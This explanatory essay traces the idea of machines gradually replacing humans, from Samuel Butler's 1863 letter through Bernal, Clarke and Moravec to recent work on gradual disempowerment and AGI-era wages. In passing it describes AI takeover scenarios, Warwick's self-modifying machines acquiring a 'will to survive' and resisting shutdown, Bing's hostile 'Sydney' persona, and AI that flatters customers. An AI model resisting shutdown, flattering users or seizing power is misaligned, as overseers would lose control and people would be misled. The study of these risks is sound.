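# Could machines gradually replace humans, and what does it mean to call this an open question?

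## What would it mean for machines to replace humans gradually?

Gradual replacement means that machines take over human roles through many small steps, none of them a seizure of power. Each step is ordinary, such as a mill buying a power loom or a bank letting software decide who gets a loan. These are cases of delegation, which means letting a machine do a task or make a decision that a person used to. People usually have a good reason to delegate. The worry is that they might keep delegating until no economic, political or cultural process needs human work or judgement any longer, a condition known as human obsolescence.

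The idea is much older than the electronic computer. Some writers have been horrified by it, and others have felt something close to parental pride. They disagree partly because "replace" can mean several quite different outcomes.

### Four meanings of replacement

The most familiar kind of replacement is the loss of jobs. Lamplighters lost their trade to electric light but went on voting, owning houses and raising children. A whole population could be in the same position if machines did all the paid work while people owned the machines and controlled the government.

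People can also lose influence while keeping their jobs. In an imaginary town, everyone earns a living by looking after machines, but software sets the budget and the prison sentences because officials stopped checking its output years ago. The inhabitants decide almost nothing. This is usually called disempowerment, the loss of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. It is relative if people stay well off, as in this town, and absolute if they cannot meet their basic needs.

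Humans could die out without first losing their jobs or their power. A country might have work for everyone and a parliament that strictly controls its machines, and still have only one child per couple. Each generation would then be half the size of the one before, with robots taking the jobs that nobody was left to fill.

Finally, humans might turn into something else. Suppose people replace their organs, then their senses, then parts of their brains with manufactured versions, while keeping their jobs, votes and families. After enough operations, no biological humans remain, although nobody has been dismissed, overruled or killed. This is a form of absorption, in which humans continue only as parts of a human-machine system or in the form of one.

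"Machines will do all the work", "people will lose control" and "people will disappear" are three separate claims that are easy to treat as one. Inferring the second from the first, or the third from the second, requires its own argument, and either inference might fail.

### Small steps, and steps that people cannot take back

Gradual replacement would not require a plan or an attacker. At each step, some person agrees to delegate more to machines, and the machines may do exactly what their users ask. In the better-known takeover scenario, a very capable AI system, or a group of people who command one, seizes power at a particular time, and people can resist for a while. A guarantee that no AI system will ever disobey its instructions would remove a main reason to fear a takeover but leave gradual replacement just as possible. What researchers now call the gradual disempowerment argument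 starts from this point. Gradual replacement could also make a takeover easier, since a country that had already delegated its army and power grid to machines would be easier to seize.

Much depends on whether people can take back a task they have delegated to machines. A driver who follows satellite navigation can switch it off and read the road signs, because she still has the skill and the signs are still there. A hospital that has dismissed its radiologists and reads every scan by software would need years to train new ones, and the people who could teach them may have left the profession. Competition can prevent a return even where people still have the skills. A trading firm that goes back to human traders while its rivals use programs that act in microseconds may go bankrupt.

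How hard it is to reverse a replacement therefore depends on how many people try at once. A single household can do without lorries, but a large city would go hungry if it gave them up for a fortnight. Reversal can also grow harder for decades without anyone having decided that it should.

### Butler's letter

The classic statement of the idea is Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius" and printed on 13 June 1863 in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler, now known as a novelist, was farming sheep in New Zealand when he came across Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species* (1859). In December 1862 The Press printed a dialogue in which he explained Darwin's theory, so he understood the theory he borrowed for the letter. Darwin praised the dialogue for giving "so clear and accurate a view" of his work, in a note reproduced by the editor of Butler's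 *Canterbury Pieces* (1914).

Butler thinks machines have developed so much faster than plants and animals, from the simple lever to the machinery of the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, that he proposes to treat machines as a new kingdom of life. He finds a counterpart to natural selection in usefulness, arguing that "subservience to the use of man" does for machines what the struggle for existence does for animals. His example is the watch, which descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction.

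In Butler's letter, people give machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power" every day. Butler expects this power to be for machines what intellect has been for humans, and he concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". The machines never rebel. People feed them, repair them and, above all, breed them, since machines cannot yet reproduce unaided. Because machines need this care, Butler expects them to treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, and he concedes that humanity would probably be better off tame than wild.

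For now, humans and machines depend on each other, but Butler thinks the balance is shifting toward machines. He argues that every day more people spend their lives tending machines, that machines already help to make other machines, and that it is in people's interest to let machines do more. He thinks it is "simply a question of time" before machines are supreme.

The letter closes with a call to destroy every machine at once. If readers object that this is impossible, Butler replies that they have proved his case, because the mischief is already done. Although he is joking, he suggests a serious way to test whether a delegation is reversible, by asking what would happen if people tried to undo it. But if they could not undo it, that would show only that they depend on machines. People could not give up wheat either, and few would say that wheat governs them. Butler needs a further argument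 to get from dependence to the "servitude" he announces.

### A country without machines

Butler rewrote his 1863 letter for a London paper in 1865 and again for *Erewhon*, the satirical novel he published in 1872. Its narrator reaches a hidden country whose only complicated machines are relics in museums. About five hundred years earlier, a learned treatise had convinced the inhabitants that machines would supplant them. The civil war that followed reportedly halved the population, and the victors destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years.

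The treatise repairs weak points in the letter. Critics say that machines cannot breed. The author replies that red clover cannot breed without the bumble bee, yet nobody denies that it has a reproductive system, and people may play the bee's role for machines. Critics also say that people will stay in charge because they will keep only the machines that serve them. The author replies that machines cannot compete with one another, so people compete on their behalf, and anyone who declines a better machine falls behind those who accept it. This improves on the letter by explaining how people can have little choice as a group even though each chooses freely.

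The treatise also explains why people cannot simply stop using machines. Steam has allowed the population to grow, and withdrawing it suddenly would be like doubling the number of mouths without adding food. There will also be no moment of alarm, because most people accept any arrangement that feeds and clothes them better for less money, so that "our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches". Butler gives that line to people who find the bargain acceptable. The treatise's author rejects the bargain because he cannot bear the thought of anything superseding his descendants.

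A second Erewhonian writer replies that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the forearm, and an umbrella is an extra organ that keeps off the rain. On this view, new machines enlarge the human body rather than compete with people, though the writer worries that the original flesh might wither from disuse. The Erewhonians sided with the first treatise. Later authors have continued to split in much the same way.

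Butler meant hardly any of this, according to his letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872. He called it an "obviously absurd theory", which he first worked out "for mere fun" and then put in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurdity plausible. The editors' note to the letter identifies his real target as Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), which argued from likenesses between nature and scripture that God had created both. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler described the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", and in a later note to Darwin he insisted that he had "intended no villainy by the machines".

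That may not be the whole story. Butler was writing to a man he admired and feared he had offended, and in his 1901 preface he traced a theory of his own, which he thought "quite sound", back to a companion article on machines. But he was right about the logic. We can't infer what watches will become from the fact that they have a pedigree, as lizards do. Two parts of the argument survive because they don't depend on the analogy. People build their lives around machines until giving them up would be ruinous, and those who hold back lose out to competitors.

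### From Bernal to Warwick

J. D. Bernal, an Irish crystallographer and committed Marxist, agreed with the second Erewhonian and went much further. According to McCray's *Worldly Devils* (2015), he trusted in rational thought and radical technology to remake society. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), Bernal imagines an eminent physiologist who breaks his neck and must choose between his body and his life. He gives up his body, and surgeons house his brain in a rigid cylinder, feed it blood from an artificial heart and lungs, and wire its nerves to instruments and mechanical limbs. Once a nerve can drive a machine, Bernal reasons, it can also connect to another person's brain, and groups of linked minds could then outlive any of their members. "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end," he writes. He thought the old human heritage would dwindle in a change that "might be as gradual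 and imperceptible" as the first appearance of life (1970 edition).

Bernal also asked who would take part. He gave his scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance", based on a discussion of social trends rather than a calculation. In his chapter on possibility, perhaps a tenth of humanity, the scientists and those who think like them, would alter themselves, and a well-fed majority would not interfere. By the time the majority noticed that something important had happened, it would be too late to act. The unaltered might live on in "a human zoo", managed so well that they would never suspect they were in one. The same process would thus transform some people and leave the rest without influence. Bernal saw two obstacles: scientists felt that they belonged with everyone else, and science had to recruit its talent from the whole population. He expected both ties to weaken with time.

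The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke published "The Obsolescence of Man" in Playboy in July 1961 and included it as a chapter in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He writes that it would be more accurate to say that "tools invented Man" than that Man invented tools, meaning that reliance on tools shaped the species that now makes them. He also argues that machines less intelligent than people might still escape human control "by sheer speed of operation", since nobody can check decisions as fast as such machines make them. People could therefore lose control of a task they have delegated well before machines could do everything else.

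Clarke's confidence rested on the maxim that whatever is theoretically possible will happen "if it is desired greatly enough". It comes from the opening of the same book, which Arsov (2025) reprints in long extracts. Clarke had good examples, such as the experts who dismissed space travel shortly before it began. But the maxim is nearly impossible to refute as a rule for prediction, because one can always blame a failure on too little desire.

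In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed building machines that see and move, then adding abilities in roughly the order in which animals acquired them, from reptile to mammal to primate to human. He compared the retina with computer programs that do similar work, and estimated that matching it takes about a billion calculations a second and matching a whole brain about ten trillion. He also gave dates for each stage. He noted that computers already played chess at grandmaster level while robots struggled to handle the pieces. Sight and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning had had very little time to evolve. If he was right, machines could take over much office work before they could do everyday physical tasks such as clearing a table.

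Moravec describes the result of gradual replacement as either "a worthy successor" to humanity or humanity itself in a new form, depending on one's point of view. Writers who regard machines as heirs in this way call the replacement "succession".

Kevin Warwick, a British cybernetics researcher, returned to competition in *March of the Machines* (1997). He argued that economic incentives drive automation and that arms races push armies to give their weapons more and more autonomy, so anyone who holds back is at a disadvantage. He added that machines able to modify themselves might come to have a "will to survive" and become hard to switch off. His scenario therefore begins as gradual replacement and ends closer to a takeover. John Durant, who reviewed the book for the New Statesman, objected that computers are expressions of human power and that people use them, not the reverse. In 2000 V.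 I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva answered Warwick in the journal Human Physiology by describing machines as man-made human organs, which is almost word for word the second Erewhonian's position. Neither reply answers the arms-race argument, because an army can be using its weapons, in Durant's sense, and still be unable to slow them down without falling behind its rivals.

### The machines in question now

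Today's debate is about artificial intelligence and uses a few terms that Butler didn't need. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do all the economically valuable work that humans can do. Compute means the computing resources that AI systems run on, and its supply limits how much work those systems can do at once. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system, or an institution, does what the people it affects want. The definition includes institutions because a company or a ministry can stop serving people even while every program inside it follows instructions.

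By that definition AGI does not exist in December 2026, but AI systems have come much closer to it in a short time. Many now work as agents, carrying out long chains of steps towards a goal with little supervision. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that the best public models succeed half of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Also in November, AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Ordinary paid work has proved harder. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

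## How could handing over tasks lead to a loss of human influence?

When a firm lets an AI agent do a day's programming, it saves money, and nobody obviously loses any influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most developed argument that people could still lose much of their influence if they delegate enough tasks. They think people influence governments, markets and cultures largely because these can't run without them, so each delegated task makes people a little less necessary and a little easier to ignore.

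According to this argument, large institutions currently give people much of what they want, partly because people deliberately steer them and partly because they depend on human work and thought. Nothing guarantees that this will continue. If machines do more of that work, both kinds of influence weaken. Where institutions already reward things that harm people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Trouble in one institution can also spread to others, since money buys political influence and politics shapes markets. If all of them become less responsive to people, people end up disempowered, perhaps permanently.

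That disempowerment could be relative, leaving people well off, or absolute, leaving them without necessities. Kulveit and colleagues imagine the relative form as a booming economy in which almost all activity consists of AI operations that serve no human purpose. They suggest the absolute form could arise if AI systems outbid people for land and energy, or if firms stopped making the things that only people buy. Relative disempowerment need not become absolute, because a tiny share of an enormous economy could feed everybody. It would become absolute only if people lost that share too, or if the price of necessities rose faster than their incomes.

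### Why institutions serve people

People control institutions explicitly when they vote, go on strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. They also influence institutions without trying to. A president who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers who will fire on it, and the soldiers may have cousins in the crowd. A coffee drinker has money to buy coffee mainly because somebody finds her work useful. Kulveit and colleagues call this second kind of influence implicit alignment. They think it may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because every society has had it. Governments have murdered and starved their own subjects, but even the worst needed enough living people to grow food and staff the police.

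Being needed is a weak protection on its own. Plantation owners depended on enslaved workers for nearly everything and treated them brutally. Workers elsewhere did better when they could quit, strike, emigrate or desert. So being needed protects people who can refuse to work, but refusing achieves nothing if a machine will do the job instead.

A reader of Kulveit's follow-up post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), raised a harder objection by asking why modern economies already support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Pensioners, for example, keep their incomes and their votes. Another reader answered that working people care about their relatives. That is surely part of the reason, and habit and law must also contribute. Pensions show that usefulness isn't the only thing that secures people a decent life, but there has never been a country where everyone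 was a pensioner, so we don't know how long pensions would last in one.

### Taxes, soldiers and oil

Governments depend on their citizens for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for officials who interpret the law. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence pushed states to become more inclusive, and Kulveit and colleagues build on his account. A country that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools. But if taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, the finance ministry gains more from a new data centre than from a healthy and educated population. A government with automated security forces would no longer depend on soldiers and police who might hesitate to fire on their own relatives. And if AI systems draft and interpret the laws, the rules may become so complicated that citizens cannot challenge them without help from another AI system.

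Governments would have good reasons to hand officials' work to AI. AI systems would work through the night, apply the rules consistently and, if the government could control them, take no bribes. A state that refused to use them might fall behind a rival that used them.

Something similar has already happened in countries that depend on oil. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The intelligence curse*, argue that AI could put every government in this position. The "intelligence curse" is their term for powerful organisations losing their incentive to invest in people because they earn their money from AI. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent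 of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies came to supply as large a share as oil does in those two countries, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was taking hold.

But oil states have turned out very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two poor countries that each came under a long-ruling autocrat in the 1970s and later earned about 8,000 dollars per person from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway, which did best of all, was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when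 it found oil, and its national fund now holds more than 300,000 dollars per inhabitant.

These cases suggest only that income from elsewhere frees a government from one restraint. Whether its people then suffer depends on the restraints that remain. That is fairly good news for rich democracies, which would already have other restraints in place when AI revenue arrived, as Norway did when it found oil. Drago and Laine are more pessimistic because they expect AI to weaken those restraints too. Surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless, removing the threat that apparently helped the Omanis. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and even an oil state needs people to run its ministries and wells. These points may all be true, but they go beyond the evidence from oil, because no oil state has ever been able to do without people altogether.

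### Culture that no longer needs human carriers

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. Recipes, songs, customs and beliefs pass from person to person, and some spread better than others. Many harmful ones spread too, but until now every part of culture has needed living people to carry it, so customs tended to spread or disappear depending on whether they helped or ruined the people who followed them.

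David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave an extreme example of this sort of selection in an interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in January 2026. He described the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect, as believing in no violence and no sex. A crusade contributed heavily to the sect's disappearance, but defeat by more warlike neighbours is one way this selection works.

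Once AI systems can write, choose and pass on ideas among themselves, an idea no longer has to help people survive to spread. It might spread simply because machines can easily reproduce it. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, fairly harmless case in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and companies trained later models on material that included these texts. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. Machine-made culture could also change faster than people learn to cope with it. Societies took years to become wary of spam and online propaganda, and they would have less time to adjust to persuasive artificial companions.

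Relative disempowerment might be hard to notice in culture. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares it to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the states where they live. Human art could likewise flourish while having little effect on where society goes.

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, grants that the old limit on culture would disappear and that this is worrying, but he doubts the rest of the argument. He argues that people would still be the audience, and that if they still had most of the money, they would decide what sold. People harmed by AI content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were thriving. Kulveit replied that culture largely sets what consumers want, so whoever produces most of it also shapes the demand for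 it. The two disagree about where preferences come from. Davidson relies on strong biological instincts, such as the wish not to die, which would probably stop a movement for human extinction from winning many converts. Those instincts offer much less protection against a taste for handing over decisions, because doing so feels pleasant and doesn't kill anyone.

### When every remedy relies on another institution

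Institutions can correct one another, but this fails if AI makes people less necessary to the economy, the state and culture all at once. If people lose their wages, for example, the state can tax AI companies and share out the money. Each such answer is sensible by itself, but it relies on another institution. Kulveit compares this to a shell game, the street trick in which the pea is always under another cup. Someone who has thought hard about the economy trusts the state to fix it, someone who studies the state trusts democratic culture, and someone who studies culture hopes for a law or a subsidy.

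Redistributing AI revenue would solve the economic problem of lost wages but make people's loss of political influence more serious. A government funded by wage taxes needs its citizens to prosper. If it instead pays most of their incomes out of AI revenue, they depend on the government, and it needs them much less. Duvenaud expects that many citizens would become full-time activists, because lobbying for a larger payment would be the only way left to get ahead. He thinks politics would become so unstable that governments would look for ways to shut people out of it.

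Institutions can also influence each other in harmful ways. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to sway legislators and public opinion, and an AI industry would have far more to spend. But this kind of feedback does not favour decline in particular. Davidson reasonably asked why institutions that begin in fairly good shape should not keep each other that way. Rich voters, for example, can protect a democracy, which can protect their wealth. Decline would require something that pushes all the institutions in the same direction. The only proposed cause is that delegating to AI is advantageous, so the argument depends on how strong that incentive is.

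### Two firms and the price of review

An invented example shows how competition could push firms to drop human review. Two firms use software to decide insurance claims, and each pays people to review the decisions. For every 100 pounds of revenue, each firm spends 5 on review and 91 on everything else, leaving a profit of 4. One firm then stops reviewing and cuts its price from 100 to 95. The other firm has to match the new price or lose its customers.

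| | Price | Other costs | Human review | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms review | 100 | 91 | 5 | 4 |
| A firm matches the lower price but still reviews | 95 | 91 | 5 | −1 |
| Neither firm reviews | 95 | 91 | 0 | 4 |

The second firm cannot go on losing money, so it stops reviewing too. Its managers may believe that review is valuable and still be right to drop it, given that their rival already has. Both firms end up with the profit they started with.

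Whether anyone has gained depends on how much the mistakes the reviewers used to catch would have cost. Suppose they would have cost customers £8 for every £100 of the original revenue. Customers now save £5 on the price but lose £8 through mistakes, so they are £3 worse off, and the firms are no better off. If the mistakes cost only £2, customers gain £3 and the firms were right to stop the reviews. Competition leads firms to drop the review in either case, because customers see the price when they buy and discover the mistakes later, if at all.

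A rule that required both firms to use human reviewers would return them to the first row of the table. Neither could undercut the other by dropping human review, so managers who wanted to keep their reviewers could afford to. An honest label might have the same effect if enough customers would pay 5 pounds extra for a human check. But a rule can become a formality if reviewers simply approve whatever the software recommends, and a foreign firm not covered by the rule can still sell at 95 pounds.

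Such a rule would also become harder to keep. If AI reduced the other costs from 91 to 40, a firm that still paid 5 for review and made a profit of 4 would charge 49, and review would take about a tenth of its revenue instead of a twentieth. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more a restriction costs, the more people gain by evading it, so they regard limits on AI mostly as a way to gain time. They add that countries which impose limits may grow more slowly than countries which don't, so people could have the least influence in the most powerful economies. They think nobody yet has a plausible plan for preventing this.

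### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that all the feedback in this story makes matters worse. In it, people lose their jobs and influence, and hardly anyone resists. He finds that hard to reconcile with history. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He expects "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, to face a resistance movement of people it has displaced. He also doubts that the European Union, China and the United States would all follow the same path, because their institutions are so different.

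He also suggests that fear of very powerful AI could transform politics before such AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life abrupt enough to change how the technology develops. If he is right, predicting human obsolescence could help prevent it by alarming people into action.

*Gradual Disempowerment* discusses protest, regulation and revolution, and gives reasons why they might fail, chiefly that AI would help governments foresee unrest and put it down. Jedlička therefore overstates the omission, but he is right that the paper contains very little about who would fight whom, or when. His own examples give his argument mixed support. He accepts that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect, that today's protests are too small to halt AI, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the order it attacks. He also allows that events might follow the paper's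 gradual scenario for a long time before a revolt interrupted them.

The disagreement is about timing. Hollywood's writers could bargain because the studios still needed them to write scripts. People have the most leverage while others depend on their work, but that is also when the damage is hardest to see. By the time everyone can see it, a strike may no longer threaten anyone. In Jedlička's favour, AI is now reaching skilled professionals, who still have work to withhold and are better placed to organise than hand-loom weavers were.

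### Everyone, or everyone except a few?

Davidson's main objection is that the argument depends on either misaligned AI or a small group of winners. Perhaps a few dozen people lead the most powerful governments and AI companies. If their AI systems obeyed them and told them the truth, they would learn that they were about to lose power, and they would be few enough to make a deal. So, Davidson argues, either the systems are not aligned or the leaders stay in charge while everybody else loses influence. In notes he describes as very rough, he guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

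It would make little difference to most people whether a handful of people kept control or nobody did, but the distinction matters a great deal for deciding how to respond. If the danger is a small elite, the familiar remedies against tyranny apply, such as divided powers and broad ownership.

Kulveit answered that much depends on whom the AI systems are aligned to. Those in a tax office would presumably serve the tax office, not the current minister. Systems that obeyed a president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would resist. He thinks people at the top of large organisations are often closer to servants than masters. He points to Britain, where officials still collect taxes in the King's name although the King has almost no say in how much they collect or where the money goes.

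Another participant in the discussion pointed out that British monarchs did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual process. The monarchy is therefore a poor example of gradual loss for Kulveit, though it does show that someone can keep a title for centuries after losing the power that went with it. Kulveit and Davidson's main disagreement is about whether the leaders of an institution control it. A chief executive who can overrule her AI systems, but whose board will dismiss her if profits fall, controls her company only within limits that competitors set.

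Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view. In his scenario, about twenty AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and customers come to prefer systems that flatter them to ones that tell the truth. Governments want to agree on limits but cannot check each other's AI, because an inspecting system would need deep access to a rival's models, and the rival cannot know that the inspector is safe. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely on the scale he described.

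One of Kulveit's co-authors, replying to Davidson, suggested a simpler way the same result could come about. Researchers might find a method of aligning AI that makes it slower or more expensive, and competition might then keep people from using it. Safe AI would then be like the reviewers in the insurance example, whom managers value but cannot afford. If alignment turns out to add almost no delay or expense, this argument no longer applies and Davidson's objection becomes much stronger.

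### Could people deal with it later?

Davidson thinks much of the work on a slow problem can wait until the trouble starts to appear, when people will understand it better and have powerful AI to help them. A sudden takeover would leave no time for this, so he would rather prepare for that now. He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of capable systems could work on the fault for years, and he expects that they would either correct it or prove misaligned enough to attempt an ordinary takeover.

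Kulveit, replying to this general line of thought rather than to Davidson in particular, asks where the helpful AI would come from. A large company or a government will probably have built it, and weaker AI will already have changed what that organisation wants and how much it needs people. Anyone who expects a superhuman adviser devoted to her own interests is assuming that individuals have somehow gained a lot of the power that organisations hold today. Duvenaud thinks governments might allow the public only restricted versions, for much the same reason that they would not want AI to help organise an effective movement against them.

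He nevertheless calls aligned advisers the biggest reason for hope. They could warn people early and help them bargain. But he is unsure whether good advice is enough, since many Europeans saw the First World War coming and tried but failed to prevent it. In comments on the paper, Duvenaud reduced the matter to whether problems of cooperation get easier or harder when everyone becomes more intelligent together, a question he says he cannot answer with confidence. If every country in an arms race had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a treaty. They might also invent cleverer threats, or see so many ways for a treaty to go wrong that nobody would sign it.

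Waiting can also erode human expertise, however clever the advisers are. Young people have little reason to spend years learning a job that they expect AI to do, and employers have little reason to train them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this can begin before the machines are good enough to do the job. A profession might therefore shrink because of a forecast and, like the hospital's radiologists, take years to replace.

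A slow loss of human influence might also speed up. Duvenaud thinks a gradual loss followed by a quick one, such as a coup, is most likely. If he is right, a takeover would become easier during the same years in which Davidson expects people to learn about the problem.

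## Would people keep income and power if machines could do all the work?

People could still earn wages even if machines could do every job. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, describes an economy that has developed AGI and keeps adding compute. He calculates that people would still earn money by working, on average more than before, but that the economy would barely shrink if they all stopped. Both can be true because a wage depends on what it would cost to replace a worker. People could therefore keep their wages but lose the influence that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, which depends on whether workers can be replaced at all.

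### What a worker earns when a machine could do her job

Restrepo, an economist at Yale University, uses the same equation for every kind of work:

X = L + Q/α

X is the amount of work done, L is the part people do, and Q is the compute machines use to do the rest. The number α is the compute needed to reproduce one unit of human work. If a machine needs 50 units of compute to translate a contract that takes a person an hour, α is 50 for that hour. Until a machine can do the job, α is infinite. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for everything people do, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. For physical work, he counts energy as part of compute. He also supposes that enough compute could make up for a missing human touch, since few parents of a sick child would refuse a far better doctor just because it was a machine.

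He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. An economy needs ever more bottleneck work to keep growing, and his examples include producing energy, feeding people and doing science. Supplementary work, in which he includes crafts, hospitality and possibly academic economics, could stay at its present level while everything else grew.

In this model, machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose only people ran the electricity grid, because they were relatively good at it. The number of people would stay the same while demand for power kept growing, so the shortage would get worse until it became profitable to use machines on the grid too. Economists usually expect trading partners to specialise in what each does relatively best, but here people can keep only supplementary work that way.

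Wages are then set by the price of compute. A translator who does the contract herself frees 50 units of compute for something else, so employers competing for her will pay up to the price of those 50 units. Above that, a machine would be cheaper. In supplementary work that people still do alone, pay must be below the price of the compute needed to automate it, or somebody would already have done so. Wages therefore stay above zero as long as compute costs something, but they cannot rise above the cost of the compute that would replace the worker, however rich the economy becomes.

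Suppose it would take 1 unit of compute to reproduce all the human work in a country, and each unit of compute produces 1 unit of output. The labour share is the fraction of the country's income that pays for human work.

| Compute supplied by machines | Total output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 99 | 100 | 1 | 1% |

Wages are the same in every row. The last column also shows how much output the country would lose if everyone stopped working, which falls from half in the first row to 1 per cent in the third. Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed" in the AGI world, whereas today's economy would collapse if half of all workers stayed at home.

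The real economy may be a long way from the third row. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, based on a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lowest figure for the brain, eight billion people would have 80,000 times the capacity of those computers. The comparison is crude because a machine may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job. Restrepo also cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make the human contribution negligible even at the highest figure for the brain.

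### Would wages really hold up?

To prove that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI, Restrepo imagines a small cross-section of workers moving to a zone without AGI and producing things the old way. They would make as much there as they used to. If that were more than they now earn outside, the economy as a whole would gain by letting them move, and a competitive economy would already have done so. Their present wages must therefore be at least as high as the old ones.

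The proof is about total wages, so a translator's pay could still fall while a nurse's rose by more. Restrepo expects pay to change gradually if a shortage of compute holds automation back, because firms would automate a little at a time. If compute is plentiful and only the software is missing, pay could drop suddenly when the software arrives. The proof also assumes that nothing is scarce except compute and human skill. People in a real refuge would need land and energy, and would have to bid for them against the machine economy. Restrepo accepts this, but expects AGI to increase the supply of both. He adds that wages and land rents together would rise in any case, and that people own the land, though tenants would not receive those rents.

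In *Discussion*, their response to the paper at its conference, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less sure that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation at all, but today's economy is already partly automated. They point out that going from here to full automation could lower wages, as has happened when machines took over the most expert parts of people's jobs. Restrepo's conclusion about wages also depends on a competitive market, which someone has to maintain. They warn that shareholders of AGI firms might gain so much political power that workers no longer received what their work was worth.

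They also question whether compute can keep growing without limit. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. The graphics chips that run AI kept improving for longer, but face the same physical limits. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do. It estimated that people would remain cheaper in many of them for decades, even if the cost of automating halved every year. If compute stopped growing, a country could stay in the first or second row of the table indefinitely.

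Some historical evidence suggests that wages can rise while the labour share falls. The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker. If output per worker is 100 and workers receive 60 per cent of it, the average wage is 60. If automation cuts their share to 50 per cent but raises output per worker to 130, the average wage rises to 65. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that a lower labour share would have raised average wages in all twelve rich countries they examined. They attribute about 16 per cent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

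These estimates are fairly rough, because the equation behind them accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the data. They also assume competitive markets. If labour's share falls because powerful firms are keeping more for themselves, wages fall with it. In Autor and Kausik's analysis, wages peak at a certain labour share for any given amount of capital per worker, and further automation below that share reduces them. Workers in Restrepo's model avoid this only because the stock of machines never stops growing. We can therefore learn something from the historical record about a fall in the labour share from 60 per cent to 50, but very little about a fall from 10 per cent to 1.

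### Work that only people can do

Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute could replace athletes, since people watch sport partly to see other humans struggle. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), Philip Trammell explores how much such tastes might matter. He imagines consumers who can get at most 10 points of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 point from human work, such as live music. Once each person has 5 units of machine-made goods, doubling that amount adds less than 0.07 points, whereas the first unit of human work adds 0.63. These consumers would end up spending almost everything on musicians, and the labour share would rise towards 100 per cent, even though nobody cared much about live music.

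Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero. People never get enough of some things that machines can supply. An army or a legal team, for example, has to outdo its rivals, however much both sides already spend. Human work also takes up the customer's time. If machine entertainment became good enough, even a free concert would not be worth the evening, and Trammell notes that few people would go back to slow, bumpy travel by horse even if the ride were free. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1 per cent of the American economy, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 per cent. The sector could grow enormously, but if most of the money went to a few stars, that growth would do little for everyone else.

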